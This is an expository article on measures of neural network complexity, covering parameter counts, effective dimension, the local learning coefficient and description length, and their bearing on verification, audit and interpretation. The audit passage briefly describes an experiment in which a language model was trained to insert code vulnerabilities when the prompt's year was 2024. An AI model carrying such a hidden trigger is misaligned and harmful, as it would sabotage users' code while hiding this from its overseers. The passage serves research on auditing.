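# Measuring and comparing the complexity of trained neural networks

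## What the complexity of a trained network could mean

A neural network is a mathematical function built from many simple arithmetic units, containing adjustable numbers that a training procedure sets from data. A complexity measure assigns a trained network a number intended to represent how complex it is. Researchers have proposed many such measures. The crudest counts the adjustable numbers; others estimate an effective dimension, the length of the network's shortest description, or how many circuits or features it contains. Complexity is of interest partly because it may help explain why networks do well on data outside their training set. People who have to check a network before relying on it would also like to predict how hard the checking will be, much as software engineers have hoped to use metrics such as cyclomatic complexity to predict which programs will cause trouble.

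"Complexity" has never had a single meaning in software measurement or in the study of neural networks. Briand, Morasca and Basili (1996) attributed many of the controversies in software measurement to people using one label for different concepts, and found "complexity" to be the most common case. The ambiguity is easy to see in neural networks once their parts have names.

### Networks and training

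Each unit, or neuron, multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds the results together with another adjustable number called the bias, and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function. The most common choice is the ReLU, max(0, z), which outputs its input when positive and zero otherwise. Without the nonlinearity, a stack of layers could do no more than a single layer, because a chain of linear maps is itself a linear map.

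A network's neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer takes its inputs from the one before. This arrangement is called the architecture, and it determines the parameter count, which is the number of adjustable weights, including biases. The ACAS Xu networks, which issue turn advisories to keep aircraft from colliding, have five inputs, six hidden layers of 50 ReLUs each, and five outputs. They therefore have 13,000 connection weights and 305 biases, or 13,305 parameters, the total given in *Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification* (2024).

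Training starts from random weights. A loss function scores how badly the network does on the training data. For a language model, the loss is usually the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each word or word fragment that actually came next. The training procedure calculates whether to raise or lower each weight to reduce the loss, changes all the weights slightly, and repeats this many times.

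Current language models such as ChatGPT and Claude use an architecture called the transformer. It cuts text into tokens (words or fragments), turns each into a list of numbers, and passes the lists through a stack of layers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) describes each layer as having two parts. An attention module mainly moves information between token positions, and a multi-layer perceptron, a small network of the kind described above, works on each position separately. Both add their output to a running total called the residual stream, so the final result is a sum of contributions from all the parts.

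### Architecture, weights and function

*Model Complexity of Deep Learning* (Hu, Chu and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two meanings of complexity. Effective complexity is the complexity of the function that a particular trained network computes. Expressive capacity is the least upper bound of effective complexity over all settings of an architecture's weights, so it describes how complicated a function the architecture could compute. The paper's example is the formula ax² + bx + c, which can express any quadratic but becomes the line x + 1 when a = 0 and b = c = 1.

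Effective complexity could describe either a network's weights or the function they compute, and the two need to be distinguished because many settings of the weights compute the same function. For example, a network with one input, one ReLU neuron, one output and no biases has two parameters, and it computes max(0, x) when both equal 1. Copying the neuron and halving both outgoing weights gives ½·max(0, x) + ½·max(0, x), which is the same function with four parameters. A thousand copies with outgoing weights of 1/1000 would compute it with 2,000 parameters.

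The two-neuron architecture can also compute the absolute value |x|, using incoming weights of 1 and −1 and outgoing weights of 1. No one-neuron network can do this, because its output is flat on at least one side of zero.

| Network | Parameter count | Sum of squared weights | Fewest ReLUs that compute the function |
|---|---|---|---|
| One neuron, max(0, x) | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Same, incoming weight × 10, outgoing weight ÷ 10 | 2 | 100.01 | 1 |
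| Neuron copied, outgoing weights halved | 4 | 2.5 | 1 |
| Two neurons, \|x\| | 4 | 4 | 2 |

The parameter count depends only on the architecture, so it is the same for the copied neuron and |x|. The sum of squared weights ranges from 2 to about 100 for the same function. Only the value in the last column is determined by the function. *Proximity to Losslessly Compressible Parameters* (Farrugia-Roberts, 2023) formalizes this idea for networks with one hidden layer of tanh units (a smooth S-shaped alternative to the ReLU). It defines a network's rank as the minimum number of hidden units needed to implement its function exactly. Two units with identical incoming weights and biases can merge into one, which undoes the copying.

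Engineers deliberately copy neurons to widen a trained network without losing what it has learned, a method proposed in *Net2Net* (2015). *When is Warmstarting Effective for Scaling Language Models?* (2026) applies the same method to language models, adding a little noise so that the copies are not identical. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, list other rewritings that preserve a ReLU network's function exactly, including reordering the neurons of a layer, rescaling weights as in the table's second row, and inserting neurons whose outgoing weights are zero.

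Networks with identical outputs can still differ in how well they tolerate damage to their weights and in how they reach those outputs. Braun and colleagues trained two-layer networks to recognise handwritten digits, made rescaled, padded and duplicated versions that computed the same outputs, and then added random noise to the weights. The rewritten versions lost accuracy faster than the originals, though duplication did less harm than the other changes because the noise partly averaged out over the copies. Barez and colleagues note that of two models with the same behaviour, one may rely on features that generalise and the other on brittle shortcuts. A person trying to understand a network therefore has to work with its actual weights, even if a simpler network could compute the same function.

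### Three tasks whose difficulty a measure might predict

Verifying a network means proving that it satisfies a stated property for every input in a stated set. A typical property is that changing each pixel of a certain image by up to 1/255 of the brightness range never alters the label the network gives it. The program that attempts the proof, called a verifier or solver, finds a proof, finds a counterexample, or stops without an answer, most often because it has run out of time. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report on an annual contest in which each task consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample and none for a timeout, and it loses 150 for a wrong answer. The difficulty of verification can therefore be measured directly, as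 solver time and as the share of tasks solved within a limit.

These figures, though, describe a network together with a property and a solver. The 45 ACAS Xu networks all have the same parameter count, yet the original verification times for their ten properties ran from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. Ladner and colleagues also give results for pairs of image classifiers, one a wider version of the other. With pixel changes of up to 2/255, a leading solver hit its 1,000-second limit on 6.6% of tasks for the narrower network and 14.3% for the wider one. In a pair built to withstand changes of up to 8/255, the rate was 1.3% for both. Timeouts are also ambiguous because existing benchmarks generally lack labels for which properties are true. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (2026) tries to fill this gap with tasks whose answer is known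 by construction.

In an audit, people or tools investigate a model to find out whether it has undesired behaviours or aims. The auditors may have no exact property to prove and may not know what to look for. The difficulty of an audit can be measured by the auditors' effort, in hours, queries or compute, and by their success. Scoring success requires someone to know the right answer, which is possible when researchers have planted the fault themselves. Barez and colleagues describe a suitable 2024 experiment, in which researchers trained a language model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. An audit of such a model can be scored by whether it finds the trigger. When an audit of a deployed model finds nothing, the model may have no fault or the auditors may have missed it.

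An interpretation of a network explains how its internal parts produce its behaviour. It is often a circuit, a subset of the network's units and connections that is enough to reproduce one behaviour to a stated accuracy. The units may be neurons or features. A feature is a direction or unit in the network's activations (the numbers its neurons output) that researchers take to stand for one concept. The size of the explanation is one sign of how hard the network is to interpret, but it can't be the only one, because the full list of weights describes any network with perfect accuracy and nobody can read it. The other sign is whether people can use the explanation, for instance to predict what the network will do on a new input or to find a fault. Explanations are also hard to produce. Barez and colleagues list researcher time, experimental complexity and slow iteration among the demands, alongside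 computing, and note that most methods for finding circuits in language models explain how the model generates one particular token.

### Five tests of a measure

A number that is to guide any of this work should meet five conditions.

1. Networks that compute the same function get the same number, or there is a stated reason why they do not.
2. The number is comparable across architectures.
3. Someone can compute it, or at least bound it, for the networks in question.
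4. It changes with what the network has learned.
5. It predicts the difficulty of verification, audit or interpretation on networks that played no part in devising it.

Measures computed from the weights alone tend to give different values to networks that compute the same function. In *Data-Free Metrics Don't Work*, Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Dahlqvist (2026) apply the rescaling trick to whole layers, multiplying the first layer of a two-layer ReLU network by a positive number b and dividing the second by b. The function doesn't change, but for several widely used norms of the weight matrices, a suitable b makes a layer's value arbitrarily large. Invariance to rescaling is not enough, according to *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (2026), because rescaling is only one of many ways to rewrite a network without changing its function.

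*Complexity for deep neural networks and other characteristics of deep feature representations* (Janik and Witaszczyk, 2020) describes a measure that stays the same under some changes that preserve a network's function, but not others. The measure is the entropy, in bits, of the patterns of on and off ReLUs in a layer across inputs, so neurons that never switch contribute nothing. For max(0, x), with inputs spread evenly between −1 and 1, the neuron is on half the time and the entropy is 1 bit. Copying the neuron leaves the entropy at 1 bit because the two copies always switch together, and rescaling has no effect either. Adding a neuron that turns on above x = ½ but has an outgoing weight of zero also preserves the function, but it produces three patterns, with probabilities ½, ¼ and ¼, which raises the entropy to 1.5 bits.

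The first condition has an exception because networks that compute the same function can differ in how hard they are to verify. One benchmark in the 2026 competition comes from Relusplitter, a tool that takes a network and a property and produces an equivalent network on which the same property is harder to verify. It does this by turning stable neurons into unstable ones. A ReLU is unstable if the verifier cannot show that it is always on or always off over the inputs in question. A measure that depended only on the function would give both networks the same number. Sensitivity to the weights can therefore be useful for predicting solver time, provided that it reflects something that affects the solver.

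Although many complexity measures exist, Hu and colleagues find that they are often specific to one type of model and usually do not allow direct comparison between types. The entropy measure, for example, relies on the ReLU's two states. Janik and Witaszczyk suggest a three-state version for sigmoid units, which flatten out at both ends, but do not develop it. Parameter counts use the same unit for every architecture, but it is far from clear that a weight in a transformer and a weight in an image classifier contribute equally to a network's complexity.

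A small change in the definition of a complexity measure can make it much harder to compute. Farrugia-Roberts gives an algorithm for the exact rank that runs in time proportional to h log h for h hidden units. Trained networks seldom contain exact duplicates, so it is more useful to ask whether a network lies within a small distance of one with low rank. That problem is NP-complete, so no efficient exact algorithm exists for it unless P = NP. Researchers can often compute only estimates or upper bounds of a network's complexity. For Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given object, they can compute only upper bounds.

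The parameter count fails the fourth condition because training does not change it. The loss does change, but it may not show what kind of solution the network has found. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) point out in *Compressibility Measures Complexity* that a network can reach a given loss by memorising its training data, which takes up a large share of its weights, or by finding a general rule that needs few of them. The fact that a measure changes during training proves little by itself. Mason-Williams and colleagues examined one statistic that describes the distribution of eigenvalues computed from a layer's weights. Earlier work had identified a range of its values as the mark of a well-trained layer, but a small but non-negligible share of 10,000 random initialisations of a layer fell inside that range before any training.

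Similar formal conditions have been tried on measures of software complexity. Elaine Weyuker proposed nine properties that such a measure should have and checked four measures against them, including cyclomatic complexity. According to *A Formal Evaluation of DepDegree Based on Weyuker's Properties* (2014), none met all nine. Smith (1991) and a co-author then constructed a measure that satisfied all nine but had no practical use, and concluded that the properties were necessary for a good measure but not sufficient. A useless measure could likewise satisfy the first four conditions here, and only the fifth, prediction on fresh networks, guards against this. That test needs a baseline, because large networks tend to score high on many measures and may also be harder to check. A measure therefore has to predict difficulty better than the parameter count does to be worth the extra effort of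 computing it.

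## Theory of size and dimension

### Parameter count

Even parameters can be counted in several ways. Some networks use the same weight many times. A convolutional layer slides a small filter across an image, so a 3×3 filter applies the same nine weights at every position. Connecting every pixel of a 32×32 greyscale image to every pixel of a same-sized output would take 1,024 × 1,024 weights, just over a million. Maddox, Benton and Wilson (2020), in *Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models*, point out that convolutional networks have far fewer parameters than fully connected ones and can still do much better on new data.

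Mixture-of-experts models have two parameter counts, the total and the number active for a given token. Some of their layers hold many alternative sub-networks, called experts, and a small component called a router sends each token to only a few of them. Suppose a layer has 64 experts of 10 million weights each and the router picks four. The experts have 640 million weights in total, of which 40 million are active for any one token. The active count is a fair guide to the computing needed per token, but it understates what the layer can do, since there are 635,376 different sets of four experts. The total is the safer figure for proving a property for every input or finding a hidden fault, because an expert that the router has not used so far may still be used on another input.

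Neither count measures how many of the weights matter. A model whose prediction is the sum of 1,000 parameters has only one adjustable quantity. Maddox and colleagues also prove a more general result in a Bayesian setting, where a prior distribution describes the plausible weights before any data arrive and a posterior distribution describes them afterwards. For a linear model with k weights and n examples, where n is less than k, the posterior is exactly as wide as the prior in k − n directions in weight space. With 200 weights and 50 examples, the data contain no information about 150 directions.

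### VC dimension and linear regions

The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension measures how flexible an architecture is. It is the largest number of points that, in some arrangement, the architecture can label in every possible way with two labels by changing its weights. A classifier that divides a plane with a straight line has three weights and a VC dimension of 3, because it can label some sets of three points in all eight ways but no set of four points in all sixteen. The VC dimension need not equal the number of weights, however. A classifier that labels x by the sign of sin(wx) has one weight and an infinite VC dimension.

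VC dimension is defined over all settings of a network's weights, so training cannot change it. A network that has learned to recognise digits has the same VC dimension as one of the same architecture that has memorised random labels. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) gives this as the main difference between the classical measures and its own, which describes one trained model. VC dimension is useful for worst-case guarantees about learning, but it cannot be used to predict which of two trained networks with the same architecture will be harder to check.

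The number of linear regions depends on the weights. A ReLU network computes a function made of linear pieces, and Janik and Witaszczyk note that each piece corresponds to one pattern of on and off neurons. With one input and one hidden layer, n ReLUs can produce at most n + 1 pieces. Adding layers greatly raises this maximum. Two ReLUs can compute a tent-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0, and each time the function is applied to its own output, the number of pieces doubles. Ten such layers use 20 ReLUs and produce 1,024 pieces, whereas a single hidden layer of 20 ReLUs can produce at most 21.

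Trained networks seem to have far fewer regions than these maxima allow. Boris Hanin and David Rolnick proved in 2019 that in randomly initialised networks, the average number of regions along a line through the input space grows only in proportion to the number of neurons. In their experiments, the counts stayed far below the exponential maximum after training. An architecture's maximum is therefore a poor estimate of how many regions a particular network has.

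The realised count has the advantage of staying the same when the layers are rescaled, because multiplying a ReLU's input by a positive number never switches it on or off. But it is a crude measure. It treats two neighbouring pieces with slopes of 1 and 1.0001 the same as two with slopes of 1 and −1, and a region that contains half the data the same as one that contains none. Janik and Witaszczyk's entropy measure addresses the second problem by weighting each activation pattern by how often it occurs.

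### Effective dimensionality

Effective dimensionality is an attempt to count only the directions in weight space that the training data pin down. The calculation starts from the second derivatives of the loss at the trained weights. They form a matrix called the Hessian, with one row and one column per weight, whose eigenvalues are the curvatures of the loss along a set of perpendicular directions. Where an eigenvalue is large, a small step raises the loss sharply, so the data fix the weights closely. Where it is near zero, the weights can move with almost no effect. For eigenvalues h₁, h₂, … and a positive constant a, the effective dimensionality is

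h₁/(h₁ + a) + h₂/(h₂ + a) + …

An eigenvalue much larger than *a* contributes nearly 1, and one much smaller contributes nearly 0. If a network has four weights and eigenvalues of 100, 10, 0.01 and 0.001, then with *a* = 1 the terms are 0.990, 0.909, 0.010 and 0.001, so the effective dimensionality is about 1.9 out of 4.

The effective dimension depends on a, so the same eigenvalues give about 3.4 when a = 0.001 and about 0.6 when a = 100. In Bayesian linear regression, a is the inverse of the prior variance, but for an ordinary trained network its value is largely a matter of convention. The size of the Hessian is another difficulty, since it has a trillion entries for a network with a million weights. Maddox and colleagues estimate only the largest eigenvalues, reasoning that most of the others are close to zero and add little.

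*Sharp minima can generalize for deep nets* (Dinh et al., 2017) raises a more serious objection to measures that equate flat minima with simple solutions. Rescaling a network's layers can change the curvature of the loss without changing the function the network computes. For example, multiplying one ReLU layer by 10 and dividing the next by 10 lowers the curvature along the first layer's weights by a factor of 100 and raises it along the next layer's weights by the same factor.

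The one-neuron network for max(0, x) shows how much this can matter. Its incoming weight is u and its outgoing weight is v. If the loss is half the mean squared error and the inputs are scaled so that max(0, x)² averages 1, the loss near the solution is ½(uv − 1)². Its Hessian there has eigenvalues 0 and u² + v². When u = v = 1, the nonzero eigenvalue is 2 and the effective dimensionality for a = 1 is 0.67. When u = 10 and v = 0.1, the eigenvalue is 100.01 and the effective dimensionality is 0.99.

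Maddox and colleagues acknowledge the problem and compare only models with the same parametrisation. This does not fully solve it, because the two versions of the one-neuron network have the same architecture and differ only in their weights. Training with weight decay, a common penalty on the sum of squared weights, may reduce the problem in practice. The penalty favours the balanced version, whose sum is 2, over the rescaled one.

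### Other effective counts and intrinsic dimension

Several different quantities have similar names. *Effective dimension of machine learning models* (2021) also tries to count the parameters that are truly active, but it starts from the Fisher information, which measures how strongly a change in the weights changes the model's predicted probabilities. The global version combines this information over the whole parameter space, so it describes an architecture, as VC dimension does. Janik and Witaszczyk use "effective dimension" for a property of a layer's activations.

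Another statistic, generalized degrees of freedom, is computed from a model's fitted values rather than its weights. It adds up how far each training example's fitted value moves per unit change in that example's own label. The total is 1 for a model that always predicts the average label, since each of the n labels moves the average by 1/n, and n for a model that reproduces every label exactly. *Measuring Neural Network Complexity via Effective Degrees of Freedom* (Zhou and Landsittel, 2026) adapts the measure to networks with yes-or-no outputs by flipping a few labels at a time and retraining.

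Rescaling does not change this score, because the score depends only on predictions. But it describes a training procedure applied to a dataset, so a trained network alone is not enough to compute it, and the retraining takes a lot of computation. With 200 examples, 20 flips at a time and 100 repetitions, Zhou and Landsittel's method requires 1,000 training runs for a network of 26 parameters. They also found that the score agreed with an effective parameter count derived from cross-validation only when the model described the data well.

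Fine-tuning means training an already trained network further on a new task. Full fine-tuning adjusts all the weights freely, but one can instead restrict the changes to a flat subspace that passes through the starting point. The intrinsic dimension of fine-tuning is the smallest number of dimensions in which this restricted training still reaches a stated level of performance. Urdshals and colleagues cite a 2021 result for RoBERTa, a language model with 335 million parameters, in which adjusting 200 numbers was enough to reach 90% of the performance of full fine-tuning.

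The figure of 200 for RoBERTa measures how much has to be added to what the model learned in its original training, not the complexity of the model itself. A model that learned more in that training might well need fewer additions. Urdshals and colleagues consider it unclear how intrinsic dimension relates to the effective dimension of the original network.

### The local learning coefficient

Effective dimensionality treats the loss around a trained network as a bowl with a shape described by the second derivatives. In neural networks, the bottom of the bowl is often a curve, a surface or several crossing surfaces, because many settings of the weights compute the same function. The mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed singular learning theory for such models. The local learning coefficient (LLC), introduced by Lau and colleagues, adapts the theory's central quantity to the neighbourhood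 of a single minimum.

Take all the weight settings near a minimum whose loss exceeds the minimum by less than a tolerance ε, and let V(ε) be their volume. As ε shrinks towards zero,

V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(m−1)

where c is a constant, λ is the LLC and m is a whole number called the multiplicity. When m = 1, the logarithm drops out, and halving the tolerance divides the volume by 2^λ. It therefore takes λ more bits to specify the weights to half the tolerance, which is the starting point for the link between the LLC and description length. The loss in the definition is an average over the whole distribution of possible data, so λ depends on the data as well as on the weights.

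Three losses with two weights show what the exponent captures. The areas below are for weights between −1 and 1, with natural logarithms.

| Loss | Near-optimal area | Area at ε = 0.01 | Area at ε = 0.0001 | LLC | Multiplicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| w₁² + w₂² | πε | 0.031 | 0.00031 | 1 | 1 |
| w₁² | 4√ε | 0.40 | 0.040 | ½ | 1 |
| w₁²w₂² | 4√ε · (1 + ½ log 1/ε) | 1.32 | 0.22 | ½ | 2 |

For the loss w₁² + w₂², the near-optimal weights fill a disc of radius √ε, whose area is proportional to ε. For the loss w₁², the second weight has no effect, so the near-optimal weights fill a strip of width 2√ε.

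The loss w₁²w₂² arises when a two-layer linear network with one weight per layer, f(x) = w₂w₁x, is trained to output zero. The loss is zero whenever either weight is zero, whatever the value of the other, so the near-optimal set is a cross along the two axes. Each arm narrows away from the centre in proportion to 1/|w|, where w is the weight that varies along the arm, and integrating this width produces the logarithm. All second derivatives are zero at the centre, so the effective dimensionality there is 0, even though a diagonal step raises the loss.

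The general way to find the exponent is to change variables until the loss is a product of even powers, u₁^(2k₁) · u₂^(2k₂) · …, times a factor that stays positive. This change also gives the volume element factors u₁^(h₁) · u₂^(h₂) · …, where the h's are exponents unrelated to the curvatures above. The LLC is the smallest value of (h + 1)/(2k) over the variables that appear in the loss, and the multiplicity is the number of variables that attain this minimum.

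The loss w₁²w₂² already has the right form, and each variable gives ½. Another example, from Lau and colleagues, is w₁²w₂⁴, whose LLC is ¼. Substituting w₁ = u and w₂ = uv into w₁² + w₂² gives u²(1 + v²) and changes the area element to |u| du dv, so the LLC is (1 + 1)/2 = 1. A 1964 theorem of Heisuke Hironaka guarantees that suitable variables exist, but finding them is impractical for most networks.

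The LLC, λ, is at most half the parameter count d. Near its minimum, a smooth loss rises no faster than some quadratic, so the near-optimal set always contains a ball whose radius is proportional to √ε. The volume of that ball in d dimensions is proportional to ε^(d/2), so the volume of the near-optimal set, V(ε), cannot shrink faster than that. The LLC equals d/2 when the loss curves upwards in every direction. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (Cullen, Estan-Ruiz et al., 2026) accordingly uses 2λ as an effective number of dimensions.

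In Bayesian learning, the exponent λ helps determine which solutions the posterior favors. With n examples, the posterior weight of the region around a solution depends, to leading order, on n times its average loss plus λ log n, and a lower total means more weight. Suppose one solution has an LLC 10 lower than another but an average loss 0.01 higher. With 1,000 examples, its loss term is 10 higher and its λ log n term is about 69 lower, so the posterior favors this simpler solution. With 10,000 examples, the differences are 100 and about 92, so the posterior favors the more complex one. Ordinary training is not Bayesian sampling, and Cullen and colleagues describe the full connection between the two as an open problem.

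### What leaves the coefficient unchanged

Near the minimum, a smooth, invertible change of variables scales small volumes by a factor that stays between two positive constants. V(ε) therefore changes by at most a constant factor, so the exponent stays the same. Rescaling the layers is a change of this kind, so the objection to effective dimensionality does not apply to the LLC. The four small networks from the comparison of architecture, weights and function illustrate the difference. The loss is again half the mean squared error, with max(0, x)² and max(0, −x)² both averaging 1.

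| Network | Parameter count | Nonzero curvatures | Effective dimensionality (a = 1) | LLC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One neuron, max(0, x) | 2 | 2 | 0.67 | ½ |
| Same, incoming weight × 10, outgoing weight ÷ 10 | 2 | 100.01 | 0.99 | ½ |
| Neuron copied, outgoing weights halved | 4 | 2.5 | 0.71 | ½ |
| Two neurons, \|x\| | 4 | 2 and 2 | 1.33 | 1 |

In these examples, 2λ equals the fewest ReLUs that can compute each function. The copied neuron has λ = ½ because its loss depends on the four weights only through u₁v₁ + u₂v₂.

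Cullen and colleagues derived formulas for networks with one hidden layer of neurons that square their input. For typical weights, and up to a certain width, a neuron with d incoming and p outgoing weights adds (d + p − 1)/2 to the LLC. The formula subtracts 1 because each neuron's weights can be rescaled without changing the network's output. Each remaining direction adds the full 1/2. One network they trained on addition modulo 53 has 1,024 hidden neurons and 162,816 weights. The formula gives it an LLC of 80,896, slightly below the maximum of 81,408, which is half the number of weights.

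This formula gives a higher LLC for a wider network that computes the same function, and the estimates for trained networks also rose with width. The value also depends on which weights can vary. For early training, when the first layer hardly changes, Cullen and colleagues treat that layer as fixed, and their formula gives at most 27,136 for the same architecture. Both formulas describe typical weights, so a trained network whose neurons have some special relation to each other could have a lower LLC.

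A low LLC need not mean that the function is simple. Lau and colleagues construct a model with one weight, f = w⁸f₁ + (1 − w⁸)f₂, in which f₁ is the identity function and f₂ is a random lookup table. The LLC is 1/16 at w = 0, where the model is the lookup table, and 1/2 at w = 1, where it is the identity function. The lookup table has the lower LLC because small changes in w near zero hardly affect the model's output. They call the example contrived, since the weights of a real network do more than blend two ready-made functions, and they leave open whether the LLC tracks some model-independent simplicity in neural networks. The example does show that comparing LLCs across architectures needs some justification beyond the definition.

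### Estimating the coefficient by sampling

Measuring V(ε) directly is hopeless in a space with millions of dimensions. Lau and colleagues instead draw weight settings w near the trained weights w*, with probability proportional to

exp(−nβ · L(w) − ½γ · |w − w*|²)

where L is the training loss, n is the number of examples, β sets how strongly the sampler prefers low loss, and γ is the strength of a pull back towards w*. The estimate of the LLC is nβ times the difference between the average loss of the samples and the loss at w*. If small disturbances raise the loss a good deal, the estimate is high.

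A single direction in which the loss is ½hw² shows why this works. Without the pull, the samples' average excess loss is 1/(2nβ), whatever the value of h. Multiplying by nβ gives ½, so each direction of ordinary curvature contributes ½, as it should. A direction in which the loss rises as w⁴ contributes ¼.

With the pull, a direction with curvature h instead contributes ½ · h/(h + γ/nβ), which is half its contribution to the effective dimensionality with a = γ/nβ. For the earlier eigenvalues of 100, 10, 0.01 and 0.001, the exact LLC is 2. The estimate would be about 0.96 if γ/nβ were 1, and about 1.7 if it were 0.001. On a bowl-shaped loss, then, the sampling method counts directions whose curvature exceeds a threshold the user chooses, and it is unaffected by rescaling only if the pull is weak enough. Lau and colleagues conjecture that their procedure targets the true LLC under suitable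 conditions on γ, but they have not proved it.

The usual sampler is stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD). It starts at w* and repeatedly takes a small step that combines the loss gradient on a random batch of data, the pull towards w*, and random noise. If the steps are too small, the sampler stays too close to w* and the estimate is too low. If they are too large, numerical errors inflate the estimate or make it diverge. The estimate can also be negative if the sampler reaches a region of lower loss than the starting point.

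LLC estimates depend heavily on these settings. When Cullen and colleagues changed only γ and the step size, their estimates for one trained model varied by orders of magnitude. Theory recommends β = 1/log n, but *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* (2025) notes that researchers often choose other values because the sampler behaves better. A common safeguard is to look for a plateau. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) tried a grid of settings on a few training runs and chose a range in which the estimate no longer depended on the step size. A plateau shows that the sampler is stable, but it doesn't show that the estimate is correct.

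The accuracy of LLC estimates can be tested only where the true value is known. The main case is deep linear networks, which have several layers but no nonlinear function between them, because Miki Aoyagi published a formula for them in 2024. Lau and colleagues found that their estimates tracked the formula closely in networks of up to 100 million parameters. In *From Global to Local*, Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025) point out that the formula gives the lowest LLC among a network's best solutions, which is only a lower bound on the LLC of a randomly generated solution. They built a stricter benchmark from solutions whose exact LLC they could calculate, and ran five samplers on it.

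Every sampler was accurate on average at some step size, but a significant fraction of plain SGLD runs diverged at the step sizes where its average error was near zero. Two variants that adapt the step size for each weight were accurate over a wider range of step sizes and ranked solutions more reliably by their true LLC. Hitchcock and Hoogland then estimated the LLC of individual components of a small transformer, whose true values are unknown. When the step size was too large, one of the adaptive variants failed visibly, while plain SGLD could return a plausible but wrong number without warning.

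*Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) proposes estimating the volume instead of the exponent. This takes far fewer samples and works for networks that are not at a minimum of the loss. However, a volume at a fixed tolerance, unlike the exponent, changes when the weights are rescaled.

Cullen and colleagues advise keeping the sampler's settings constant when comparing networks. Lau and colleagues, however, found that they had to tune the settings separately for networks of different sizes, because larger networks tend to need smaller steps. The two approaches are compatible when comparing checkpoints of one training run, or networks of the same architecture trained in different ways. They conflict when comparing a small network with a large one, and some of the difference between the two estimates may come from the sampler.

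## Theory of description length

The learning coefficient λ can be interpreted in terms of information, because halving the tolerance on a network's loss takes λ more bits of precision. Description length defines complexity as the number of bits needed to transmit a network, or to transmit data with the network's help, under a stated code. Bits are the same unit for every architecture, but the result depends heavily on the code.

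### Kolmogorov complexity

The most general way to describe an object is to write a program that outputs it. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x and halts. A string of a million ones has low complexity because a short loop prints it. A string of a million coin flips almost certainly has a complexity close to a million, because there are far fewer short programs than long strings. Fewer than one string in 1,000 has a program 10 or more bits shorter than itself.

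The description length of a neural network can refer to its weights or to the function it computes. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (Shaw, Cohan et al., 2025) uses the length of the shortest program that computes the function, which is the same for all networks that compute it. The description of the weights can be much longer. For example, rescaling the weights of a network with a million hidden ReLUs, using a separate random 16-bit factor for each ReLU, can add up to 16 million bits to the description of the weights without changing the function. Copying neurons adds very little, because a program can generate the copies with a loop.

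The length also depends on the programming language, but the invariance theorem limits this dependence. For any two general-purpose languages, there is a constant C such that every string's complexities in the two languages differ by at most C. A program in one language can begin with an interpreter for the other, so C is roughly the length of an interpreter. The constant hardly matters for a network with billions of bits, but it can matter for a small one. The 13,305 parameters of an ACAS Xu network take up about 426,000 bits at 32 bits each. If C is 100,000 bits, two such networks whose complexities differ by 50,000 bits in one language may rank in the opposite order in another.

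No program can compute K(x) for every x. Running all programs in order of length until one prints x does not show that it is the shortest, because some shorter programs will still be running and there is no general way to tell whether they will ever halt. Suppose a 10,000-bit program computed K. A slightly longer program could use it to go through all strings in order and print the first one whose complexity exceeds a million bits. That string would have a description of little more than 10,000 bits, which contradicts its complexity of over a million.

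Upper bounds on a string's complexity are easy to find, since any compressed file together with its decompressor is a program that outputs the original. For lower bounds, Gregory Chaitin proved in 1974 that every formal system has a limit L such that the system cannot prove that any particular string has a complexity above L. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) note in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that L is often no more than a few thousand, whereas the largest AI models hold terabytes.

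Upper bounds on the complexity of two networks therefore do not establish which network is more complex. If a compressor reduces one network to 3 GB and another to 5 GB, the sizes only measure how well that compressor does on the two files. The second network may still have the lower complexity, because a better compressor might shrink it to 1 GB. Ruling this out would require proving that the second network has no description shorter than 3 GB, which Chaitin's theorem makes impossible.

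Ordinary compressors do badly on neural network weights. In *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking*, DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues (2024) explain that the compressed size mostly reflects noise from the random starting weights and from training, which no general method can identify and remove. They instead look for simpler weights whose loss is within a tolerance ε of the original and compress those, which gives files 30 to 40 times smaller than naive compression does. This compressed size is an upper bound on the complexity of the simplified network, but the original may be more complex.

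*Characterizing Learning in Deep Neural Networks using Tractable Algorithmic Complexity Analysis* (Bakhtiarifard, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) estimates the complexity of a network's weights from small pieces. The method rounds the weights to whole numbers, separates their binary digits by position, and cuts each grid of digits into blocks of at most 4×4. A precomputed table lists how often small Turing machines (idealised computers) output each block, and frequent outputs count as simple. The method can miss any pattern larger than a block. For example, it would rate a freshly initialised network as highly complex, although a pseudorandom generator produced all its weights from a short seed. The paper uses random weights as the reference when comparing trained models, so a score below the reference does not mean that K is lower.

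### Codes used in practice

The simplest code stores every weight at a fixed precision. A model with 7 billion weights takes 112 billion bits (14 GB) at 16 bits per weight, and 28 billion bits (3.5 GB) at 4 bits. These figures are the same for every model with 7 billion weights, so description length at a fixed precision is just the parameter count multiplied by a constant. It can distinguish networks of the same size if each is stored at the lowest precision at which it still works acceptably.

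A two-part code transmits the model first and then the data, encoded with the model's help. An item to which the model gives probability p costs −log₂ p bits, so a prediction made with probability ½ costs 1 bit and one made with probability 1/1024 costs 10. Added up over the training data, this is the usual training loss in bits. The total is

L(model) + L(data given the model)

and the minimum description length principle recommends the model with the lowest total. Adding a bit to the model is worthwhile if it saves more than one bit on the data. A network that memorises random labels achieves nothing by this standard, because any saving on the labels reappears as extra bits in the weights.

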